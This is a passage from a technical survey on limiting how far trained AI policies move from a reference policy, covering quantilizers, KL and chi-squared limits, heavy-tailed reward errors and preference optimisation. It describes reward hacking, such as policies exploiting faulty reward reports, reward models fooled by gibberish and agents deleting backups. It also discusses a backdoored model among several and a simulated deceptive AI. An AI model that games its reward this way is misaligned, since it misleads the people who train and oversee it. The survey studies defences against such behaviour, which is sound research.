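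Cohen and colleagues overstate the protection from KL regularisation when they write that it keeps any very bad outcome very unlikely if it is unlikely under the reference. The KL ceilings show that this is guaranteed only for outcomes that the reference rules out entirely.

The theorem describes a policy after complete optimisation, and a short training run can look very different. With a large β, the KL-penalised solution changes each probability by roughly

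q(a) · (r(a) − average reward) / β

In the three-action example, the first small step adds about 140,000 times as much probability to the removal of duplicates as to deletion. Deletion starts with so little probability that it can hardly gain any at first, and an algorithm that learns from samples would rarely see it. An absolute limit may therefore look harmless in early training. Once the budget is used up, the only way to raise the reward further is to move probability from the removal of duplicates to deletion. The theorem is therefore a good description of which behaviour is favoured under the limit, though it predicts any particular run poorly, and it matters more as optimisation becomes more thorough.

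It also leaves out how much probability the optimal action gains. An absolute limit caps that gain at the budget, so it does offer some protection.

### When an absolute limit is enough

Suppose no action can cost more than L. A total variation limit of d moves at most d of probability from cheaper actions to more expensive ones, so

expected cost under the new policy ≤ expected cost under the reference + L · d

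When the worst loss is $50,000, a limit of 0.01 allows up to $500 of extra harm per task. Keeping the extra harm to 45 cents, as the 0.1-quantilizer did, would require a limit of 0.000009. Training could then raise the probability of removing duplicates by at most nine in a million, so it would achieve almost nothing.

For an agent that only suggests file names, though, the absolute limit gives the better guarantee. Suppose a bad name costs at most $1 and the reference suggests one in 20% of cases, for an expected cost of 20 cents. A total variation limit of 0.01 keeps the expected cost at or below 21 cents. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is $2, twice the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. In general, the absolute limit gives the better guarantee when L · d is less than (c − 1) times the reference's expected cost, where L is the worst possible loss, d is the total variation limit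 and c is the ratio cap.

A relative limit therefore gives little protection when the reference does many small harms, and the first premise must specify that the reference's failure rate is small even after multiplication by c. A human programmer who introduces a serious bug in one program out of a hundred is a good reference for a 0.5-quantilizer but useless for a 0.01-quantilizer, because the limit would then allow a serious bug in every program.

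Carey shows that if losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes either from maximising the proxy, which can lose no more than the bound, or from copying the reference. An intermediate quantilizer has a worse guarantee than at least one of these. These results don't justify absolute limits in general, because a developer who can't list the possible disasters usually can't estimate how bad the worst one would be. They do apply where engineering sets the bound. For example, if an agent works on a copy of the user's files and cannot touch the originals, the developer can estimate the worst loss.

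### Repeated decisions

A 0.1-quantilizer that faces the backup decision every day could delete the backup about once in 270 years, compared with once in 2,700 for the reference. If each decision causes separate harm and the situations stay the same, the total harm is still at most ten times the reference's.

When harm takes several steps, the increases in probability at each step multiply. Suppose erasing a backup requires the agent to find the disk, unlock it, override a warning and confirm, and the reference takes each step with probability 0.01 after the previous ones. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in 100 million. Applying a fresh 0.1-quantilizer at every step can raise each step's probability to 0.1 and the probability of the whole sequence to one in 10,000. Each step becomes 10 times as likely, but the sequence becomes 10,000 times as likely. A cap on each token compounds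 over a long command in the same way.

MIRI's announcement acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilize once over complete plans, which would keep the probability of the four-step sequence at or below one in 10 million. But the agent then has to share one factor of 10 among all its decisions. If it spreads that factor evenly over 20 decisions, it can raise an action's probability by only about 12% at each one, which may be too little for useful work.

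Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) offers a more flexible answer for problems with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy replaces the unknown harm from a single choice with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and can be computed in polynomial time, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the method assumes that harm takes the form of a penalty at each step, which can represent the erased backup only if the state records which steps the agent has already taken.

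### Where a trustworthy reference would come from

Several objections raised on AI safety forums are to the first premise, not the mathematics. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers the most natural construction, which is to train a model on human writing, sample from it many times and keep the best answer. Choosing the best of N samples satisfies a ratio cap of N, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its reference probability.

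Jermyn argues that taking more samples makes the agent more capable only by selecting answers that are less typical of the trusted distribution, so risk rises with capability. A model of human text can also imitate people or machines that nobody should trust. With enough samples, the selected answer might come from a simulated deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The method also takes a lot of compute. A thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model.

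A commenter replied that quantilizers were never supposed to make generative models safer, but that they should be safer than other ways of optimising when the reference is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worried more about an unsafe reference than about the safety lost through filtering, and suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to save computation. Separating the two risks seems right, because the 1/f bound already limits how much filtering can increase expected harm, but it can't show that the result is safe if the reference's own harm is unknown.

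The guarantee holds even if the hidden cost of an action has no upper bound, contrary to another commenter's misreading. The proof requires only that the reference's average cost be finite. The guarantee may still be worth very little. If an action that the reference takes one time in a million costs $10 billion, that action alone adds $10,000 to the reference's expected cost.

Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) raises a harder case, in which most plans that achieve the goal are unsafe. Suppose the reference produces a working cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, and nine in ten of the plans that work would kill people. To deliver a cure, a quantilizer must choose from the top billionth of plans, so it picks a lethal one 90% of the time. This is still within the bound, which allows a billion times the reference's risk of 0.9 in a billion, or 90%. Kwa suggests directly training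 the agent to avoid actions such as murder. This gives up part of the second premise, because the developers must then be able to name at least some of the harms.

The reference's actions may also come from people or systems that are gaming the proxy. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, a reader compared the problem to paying teachers by their students' test scores. In Carey's version, a quantilizer would hire at random from the teachers whose students scored above some threshold, which works if the amount of "counterfeit performance" among those teachers is limited. Carey conceded that there was not yet an argument for such a limit, since all of the teachers might exploit the tests as far as they could.

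Kalai and colleagues rely on a weaker version of the first premise. They take several models and assume that s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their method picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes the probability each model gives that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it declines to answer. They prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whichever answers are unsafe.

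Suppose two of three models are safe and the third has a hidden backdoor. A malicious program has probability 0.01 under the third model and one in a billion under each of the others. The method draws this program about once in 300 rounds but accepts it about three times in every 10 million times it is drawn. The overall chance of accepting it is therefore one in a billion per round, the same as its probability under each safe model.

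The safe models must often give similar probabilities to the same answers, or the method will mostly decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, since even harmless language models can overlap very little. The protection also depends on the models failing in different ways. The method blocks a backdoor planted in one of the three models, but not a prompt that defeats the safety training of all three.

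## When the proxy reward has extreme errors

A KL limit can protect against errors in the proxy reward only if extreme scores are rare enough. This depends on the tail of the reward, meaning the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above a threshold t, and how fast that chance shrinks as t rises.

A score has a heavy tail if P(score > t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(λt) · P(score > t) grows without limit for every λ > 0. Any other tail is light. Adult heights have a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while financial returns have a heavy one. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

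A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward heavy-tailed in practice if its scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range they cover.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. The proof by Kwa and colleagues constructs such a policy:

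1. Pick a high threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all outcomes scoring above t by one common factor, so that together they have probability c/t. Shrink all other probabilities by another common factor.
2. Each outcome above the threshold scores more than t and together they have probability c/t, so the average reward rises by at least about c.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

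Since c can be any number, the gain has no limit.

Suppose the proxy reward for tidying files is the number of gigabytes that a faulty program reports as freed. Under the reference policy, the chance of a report above t gigabytes is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average report is 1.5 gigabytes. The new policy seeks out the faults that produce enormous reports and raises the chance of a report above t to 100/t.

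| Threshold t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | about 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | about 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000001 | about 150 | 0.00004 | 10¹² |

The average report becomes a hundred times larger in every row, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. If the tail were light, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t³, the same change would add about 100 gigabytes and produce a KL divergence of about 100 nats at every threshold.

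The user gains nothing from the faulty reports. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value of the outcomes has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can hardly improve on the reference's true value. They use the name "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward soars but the true value doesn't change, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because the policies in the table behave almost exactly like the reference and are more useless than destructive. But if the true losses also have a heavy tail, the same construction works on the losses, and a policy with a tiny KL divergence can do enormous harm on average.

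The closed-form solution for the KL penalty also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising total Z is infinite for every β, so increasing the penalty on deviation does not help.

The result also applies to language models because a text's reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of each whole text by a factor that depends on its reward. Any distribution over whole texts corresponds to a set of next-token probabilities, so a language model could in principle produce the resulting distribution.

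The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. An algorithm that learns from samples will hardly ever encounter an outcome with probability 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to rise together, which could still raise the true value. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the proxy reward is large, making an exploit more extreme raises the reward further while adding little divergence, and lowering the quality of ordinary responses frees some of the budget for this.

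Heavy-tailed errors would still cause some problems under a different divergence. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer picks from the top share of the reference's actions. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it was without selection. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds, but the agent has used its permitted deviation from the reference to select for errors.

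### What a light tail guarantees

With a light tail, a KL limit does bound the gain in proxy reward, and the bound shrinks to zero along with the limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives an exact figure for rewards that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The condition is that, under the reference policy,

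log E[exp(λ(r − average r))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

where σ plays the part of a standard deviation. A standard inequality for KL divergence then gives, for any positive λ,

λ · gain ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right side smallest gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

A limit of 0.1 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 0.45σ, and a hundred times as much divergence allows only ten times the gain. No training algorithm can exceed this bound. The version that Mroueh and Nitsure later published keeps the same condition.

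Choosing the best of n samples can bring the gain close to the ceiling. The KL divergence is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for a thousand samples, which limits the gain to 3.4σ. For normally distributed scores, the actual gain is about 3.2σ.

If the tail is somewhat heavier but still light, such as an exponential tail, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to KL. This is why 100 gigabytes required about 100 nats in the light-tailed version of the example. Mroueh notes that Pinsker's inequality gives a square-root bound for any bounded reward, but that reward models usually have unbounded outputs, so the condition on the tail is necessary.

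These bounds apply to the proxy, and the true value is harder to guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if both the true value and the error have light tails, the true value has no upper bound, and the error is independent of it. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the result can fail even if the proxy is right on average at every true value. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, but only responses with true values between −1 and 1 have errors, and those errors are large. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks responses from this middle range with large positive errors, so the true value stays at or below about 1 however high the score.

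Real errors probably depend on quality in some way like this. Mroueh shows that if the proxy increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference, the upper bound on true improvement contains a negative term proportional to a KL divergence. The square-root term dominates at first and the negative term later, which fits the common observation that true quality rises early in training and then falls.

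### Measurements on reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but Llama 7B-chat is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

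Drawing 30,000 samples reveals little about outcomes too rare to appear among them, so they also searched for high-scoring text by changing tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model. This text, mentioned earlier, has a reference probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Using it 1% of the time raises the average reward by only 0.026, for a divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always choose from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 ordinary responses, which would raise the average by more than four standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

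The text's extra score of 2.57 points, divided by the logarithm of its rarity (1,340 nats), is about 0.002 points per nat. Catastrophic Goodhart requires texts for which this ratio is very large, and the search found no texts with a ratio close to that.

Later work weakens that reassurance. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model without any KL penalty to produce nonsense that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. The nonsense scored 33.6 or 43.8 on average, depending on the setup, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random text. Extreme errors therefore exist in strong reward models, and the 2024 search may have missed similar ones. But the experiment did not measure how improbable the nonsense is under an ordinary reference policy, so it is unknown whether producing it would require only a small KL divergence.

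Estimating the tail is also difficult. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from several language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model appeared to make its tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of thirty. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou rescaled them, and then they looked light-tailed. The same statistical problems also affect any claim about the tail of a reward model. Zhou points out that the 2024 tests did not check whether their estimates stayed stable under a fitted model of the tail.

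*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found large differences between prompts. In that paper, a "heavy" tail means that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, so the result is not evidence of the unbounded errors in the theorem. But it suggests that a single tail estimate for a reward model can hide a lot of variation between prompts.

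### Why chi-squared divergence resists

In the table above, chi-squared divergence rises from 10⁸ to 10¹² while KL falls towards zero. Chi-squared weights each new probability by roughly its ratio to the reference probability, while KL weights it by the logarithm of that ratio. Moving to rarer outcomes shrinks the new probability but raises the ratio much faster.

The general bound takes one line. The gain in average reward is the reference's average of (p/q − 1) · (r − average r), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

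gain ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of r under the reference)

A chi-squared limit caps the gain in reward as long as the reward has a finite variance. In the gigabyte example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 0.1 caps the gain at 0.27 gigabytes, no matter how large the faulty reports are. If the variance is infinite, as it would be with a tail of 1/t², a chi-squared limit fails too. A ratio cap would still work, because it needs only a finite average.

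With KL, the best policy gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. With chi-squared, the probability is proportional to q(a) · (r(a) − t) for rewards above a cut-off t and zero below it, so even a huge error in the reward raises the probability only in proportion to the error's size.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, compared the two in training. They used Rényi divergences, whose order is a number that sets how strongly large ratios count. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). Open reward models often still look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the tail heavier by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward.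 Under KL, the true reward rose and then collapsed as the proxy kept rising, while under orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy instead attacked a reward model with nonsense.

These runs support the theory, but they all used the same penalty coefficient. A Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL, so the same coefficient makes a stricter penalty, and some of the stability may come from allowing less change. The heavy tails were also artificial, so the runs show what would happen if rewards were heavy-tailed, but not whether actual rewards are.

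### Limiting actions or limiting visited states

A bound on the proxy's gain does not yet say anything about the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, supply the link. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

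true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The standardised proxy is the sum of ρ times the true reward and √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated remainder, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Training may raise the remainder instead of the true reward, but by Cauchy–Schwarz the remainder's average can rise by at most √χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) times this maximum from the proxy gain, then dividing by ρ, gives a lower bound on the true gain.

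With ρ = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.5 if the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. To use the theorem, the developers need a rough estimate of ρ, so they must be able to check the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The assumption is otherwise mild, because the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the reference policy rarely reaches.

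Here χ² compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, giving less weight to later steps. The KL penalty in language model training compares only the actions the policies would take in a given state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, but they differ when actions change which states come next. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward.

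Visits are harder to limit than actions because nobody can compute their frequencies directly. The group trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence.

The experiments tested the limits in five environments with flawed proxies. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and unrestricted training taught automated cars to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs with the best coefficient for that limit. For the limit based on visits, the table gives the better of two variants, one counting states alone and one counting states with actions.

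| Environment | Reference | No limit | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Visits, KL | Visits, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
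| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Training without a limit did worse than the reference every time. The case for limiting visits is strong, because in the pandemic and glucose simulations limits on visits clearly improved on the reference, while limits on actions gave almost no improvement. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did much better only for the robot, KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation, and chi-squared's lead of 0.13 with the language model is smaller than the spread between KL runs. Each coefficient was also chosen using the true reward, which a developer often cannot do, though chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients than KL.

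### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of responses that people have ranked. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inverts the closed-form solution for the KL penalty to get an implied reward from the policy, equal to β times the logarithm of the probability ratio. Training adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the rankings.

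*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces χPO, which takes the probability ratio z and replaces log z with z + log z. This change corresponds to a penalty combining KL and chi-squared. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach only about 1 + R/β, versus roughly exp(R/β) under KL. In the earlier two-action example with a mistaken reward of 10 and β = 1, the combined penalty raises the probability of deleting the backup to about 0.000009, compared with 0.0216 under KL alone.

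After training on n ranked pairs, the method is guaranteed to produce a policy whose average true reward is at most a constant times √(C/n) below that of any chosen comparison policy, where C is one plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. For DPO, the corresponding quantity depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so a single badly covered policy can make the bound too loose to be useful. The guarantee assumes that the rankings follow a standard statistical model, that the model can represent the ideal policy, that implied rewards are bounded, and that β suits the comparison policy. The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how errors scale than for predicting their size.

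In a test on summarising text, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8% at a common setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), a difference within the margin of error. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. χPO therefore protects against a weak penalty and long training more than it improves a well-tuned run. As in the Rényi experiments, the same β does not make different methods equally strict.

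### What a strict limit costs

A limit on probability ratios restricts a disaster and a brilliant solution equally if the reference produces each once in a million attempts. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets the probability of either rise to at most 0.1%. The corresponding KL limit, 0.693 nats, allows up to 6.8%. If the reference finds the solution in 10% of attempts, the chi-squared limit lets that rise to 40%.

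Strict limits are therefore most useful when the reference is already capable and training only has to make it more reliable. They work poorly for teaching a model something it almost never does. The guarantee for χPO has the same weakness. C is about a million for a policy that always produces the one-in-a-million solution, so the method would need about a million times as much data to match that policy.

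Hsu and colleagues observed this effect when choosing among sampled answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As the number of samples rose to 1,024, selection rules based on KL eventually chose less accurate answers, even though the proxy scores kept rising. A chi-squared rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early, even where the proxy was reliable enough for further gains. A rule that moved between the two according to each prompt's estimated tail was more accurate than chi-squared alone. With fewer than about 50 samples, however, the tail estimate can be too noisy to guide the choice.

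## When the reference is nearly certain

If the reference gives a useful action almost no probability, some limits rule the action out entirely. Suppose a token begins the right answer, and training should raise its probability from 10⁻¹² under the reference to 0.5. The table shows how large the change to 0.5 is under each measure, for several reference probabilities.

| Reference probability | Absolute change | Ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
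|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 500 | 2.8 | 249 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 13.1 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 | 5 × 10²³ | 26.9 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 0 | 0.5 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹². A ratio cap of 2 lets that probability rise only to 2 × 10⁻¹², whatever the reward. The KL divergence needed to make a token likely also grows without bound as its reference probability approaches zero, but only logarithmically. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, this token reaches a probability of 0.5 when its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 27.6β. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and β is 0.1, the token's odds can rise by a factor of at most 22,000, which leaves its probability at about 0.00000002. If β is 0.001, the same reward makes the token almost certain.

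The case in the last row of the table rarely arises in language models, but *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them. Sampling also can't show how improbable they are. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, a developer can be 95% confident only that the probability of sampling one is below 0.00037. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 would usually be absent from those samples, as would one with a probability of 10⁻¹².

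### Cloned policies that become falsely certain

KL grows much faster when actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies a common way to train such robots. Developers record an expert performing the task and train a neural network to imitate the recordings (behavioural cloning). In each state, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. The network then becomes the reference policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

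If the new policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has μ₀ and σ₀, the divergence is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

The part due to the gap between the means is (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). The table uses a gap of 0.1 and a new policy with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column is 0.1/σ₀², the rate at which the reference's log probability density falls at a distance of 0.1 from its mean.

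| Reference's standard deviation | Mean-gap term (nats) | Whole KL (nats) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 9,995 | 100,000 |

About half of the divergence in the lower rows comes from the new policy's wider spread, so the penalty also discourages that policy from varying its actions.

For each action, the KL penalty adds the slope in the last column, multiplied by the penalty coefficient, to the gradient that training follows. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient therefore grows as one over the reference's variance. As the variance approaches zero, the pull towards the reference's mean grows without limit, even if that mean is a poor guess.

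Cloning tends to produce such small variances away from the expert's demonstrations, where the clone has the least evidence. The training objective rewards the network for giving high probability to the expert's actions in the recorded states, but does not directly constrain the variance elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the clone's variance was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero away from them, where it kept falling as cloning continued.

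To isolate the effect of certainty, the researchers gave several references the same mean, which earned 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking and running tasks. They set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the robots' performance stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. A variance of 0.001 is a standard deviation of about 0.03, so these problems start well before the last row of the table.

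### Evidence or accident

Freezing an action is right if the reference's certainty rests on evidence. Suppose an agent's demonstrations include thousands of cases in which people could have deleted the only backup and none did. The reference therefore gives the deletion a probability of 10⁻¹². It also gives 10⁻¹² to the command that would restore an archive in a new file format, but the demonstrations include no such archives, so this probability is an accident of fitting.

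A relative limit treats the two actions the same because it depends only on the reference's probability. A ratio cap of 2 keeps the probability of each at or below 2 × 10⁻¹². A total variation limit of 0.01 lets either probability rise to 0.01, however certain the reference is. The agent could then delete the backup in one task out of a hundred, but it would still fail to restore 99 archives out of a hundred. Switching to an absolute limit therefore removes the protection against the deletion and hardly helps with the archives.

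Telling justified certainty from unjustified certainty requires estimating how much the demonstrations reveal about each state. An expert may act unpredictably even in a familiar state, and that uncertainty is different from having no data. A well-calibrated reference would put most of its probability on a few actions where experts reliably agree, and spread it widely in unfamiliar states.

A reference that becomes broad in unfamiliar states also gives more probability to harmful actions there, so a relative limit permits more of them. The robot experiments could not measure this risk because a fall in a simulator does no harm, and extra freedom to explore is almost all benefit. For an agent with access to real files, a reference that is wrongly certain the agent should do nothing in an unfamiliar situation may be safer than one whose uncertainty is well calibrated.

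### Repairing the reference

The simplest fix is to set a minimum variance. This stops the KL from exploding, but Rudner and colleagues consider it insufficient. Every neural-network clone in their experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and the clones still led to poor training. A minimum leaves the penalty as strong in unfamiliar states as it is near the demonstrations. If the clone's mean is off by 1 in an unfamiliar state, the mean-gap term is 50 nats with a variance of 0.01, but only 0.5 with a variance of 1. But raising the minimum to 1 everywhere would also weaken the penalty near the demonstrations, where the clone is right.

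Several other repairs failed for related reasons. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so the gradient grows as one over its scale instead of one over the variance. But the scale also became small away from the demonstrations, and the robot hand learned nothing useful. Rewarding the clone for randomness raised its variance, but more near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalising large network weights did not correct this, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse.

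Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones. Its variance starts at a preset level and falls only near recorded states, so it stays high in unfamiliar ones.

They tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The hand had to turn a pen to a target position or open a door, and earned a reward only for finishing. Each experiment used six random seeds. The new method beat every competitor on all three robots and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. It opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 interactions, while the previous leading method needed four times as many.

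The algorithms in these comparisons differ in many ways, so a separate experiment on the door task is better evidence that the variance matters. Every reference in that experiment used the Gaussian process's mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time on its own, and only the variance differed. With variances from neural networks, the trained policies never succeeded more than 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, success approached 100%. Training with a falsely certain reference therefore did worse than copying the reference's average action.

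On one of the running robots, the method worked as well with a single demonstration as with 15. It is also practical at this scale, since a unit of training with 15,000 data points took 47 seconds rather than 12 seconds. But the time to compute each probability grows with the square of the number of data points, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a language model trained on trillions of words.

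### Over-confident language models

Language models face a similar risk because supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, uses the same kind of objective as behavioural cloning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this objective makes models over-confident and quickly reduces the entropy of their next-token probabilities (how evenly the probability is spread). In *POPE* (2026), models fine-tuned this way before reinforcement learning kept a low entropy and solved fewer hard problems than models trained with the paper's own method. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a gentler form of fine-tuning that preserved more entropy and gave better results after reinforcement learning.

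In these experiments, further training started from the fine-tuned model. A model that starts with low entropy rarely samples anything new, with or without a penalty for deviating from a reference, so the results don't show how much harm a falsely certain reference does.

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines what happens when the reference is a distilled model. Developers often distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, then train the smaller model on human preferences. Distillation can remove rare behaviour. If the distilled model is also the reference, the policy seldom produces the missing behaviour, and the KL penalty makes it harder to recover.

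The first test used artificial data in eight clusters. The larger model covered six clusters, and its distilled version covered three or four. The goal was to produce points from one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs, training the larger model and then distilling it gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. Extra training did not make up for distilling first.

The test on actual language models is less convincing. Preference training started from either a 360-million-parameter model or a 135-million-parameter one, so the larger model may have done better simply because of its size. The reward also favoured text to which a low-temperature copy of the larger model assigned high probability. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards common text, so the experiment is weak evidence about recovering rare behaviour.

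Cha and Cho also argue that DPO, which trains directly on ranked pairs of responses, stalls when the preferred response is very rare under the reference. The strength of its gradient depends on

z = β · (growth in the log ratio of preferred to rejected since the reference)

and fades as z becomes large. Their argument assumes that the policy already gives the two responses similar probabilities. But training normally starts from the reference itself, where z is zero and the gradient has half its maximum strength, however rare the preferred response is. With β = 0.1, z reaches 5 only after the ratio has grown by a factor of e⁵⁰, far more than a one-in-a-trillion response needs. With β = 1, the gradient is already faint after growth by a factor of 148. A very rare response can therefore stay frozen under strong regularisation, but not because it gets no gradient at the start.

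Unlike the cloned robots, a language model can be less certain where it knows less. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to add numbers of up to N digits and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer ones. Whether an answer was right depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digits instead of treating the number as shorter. The model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

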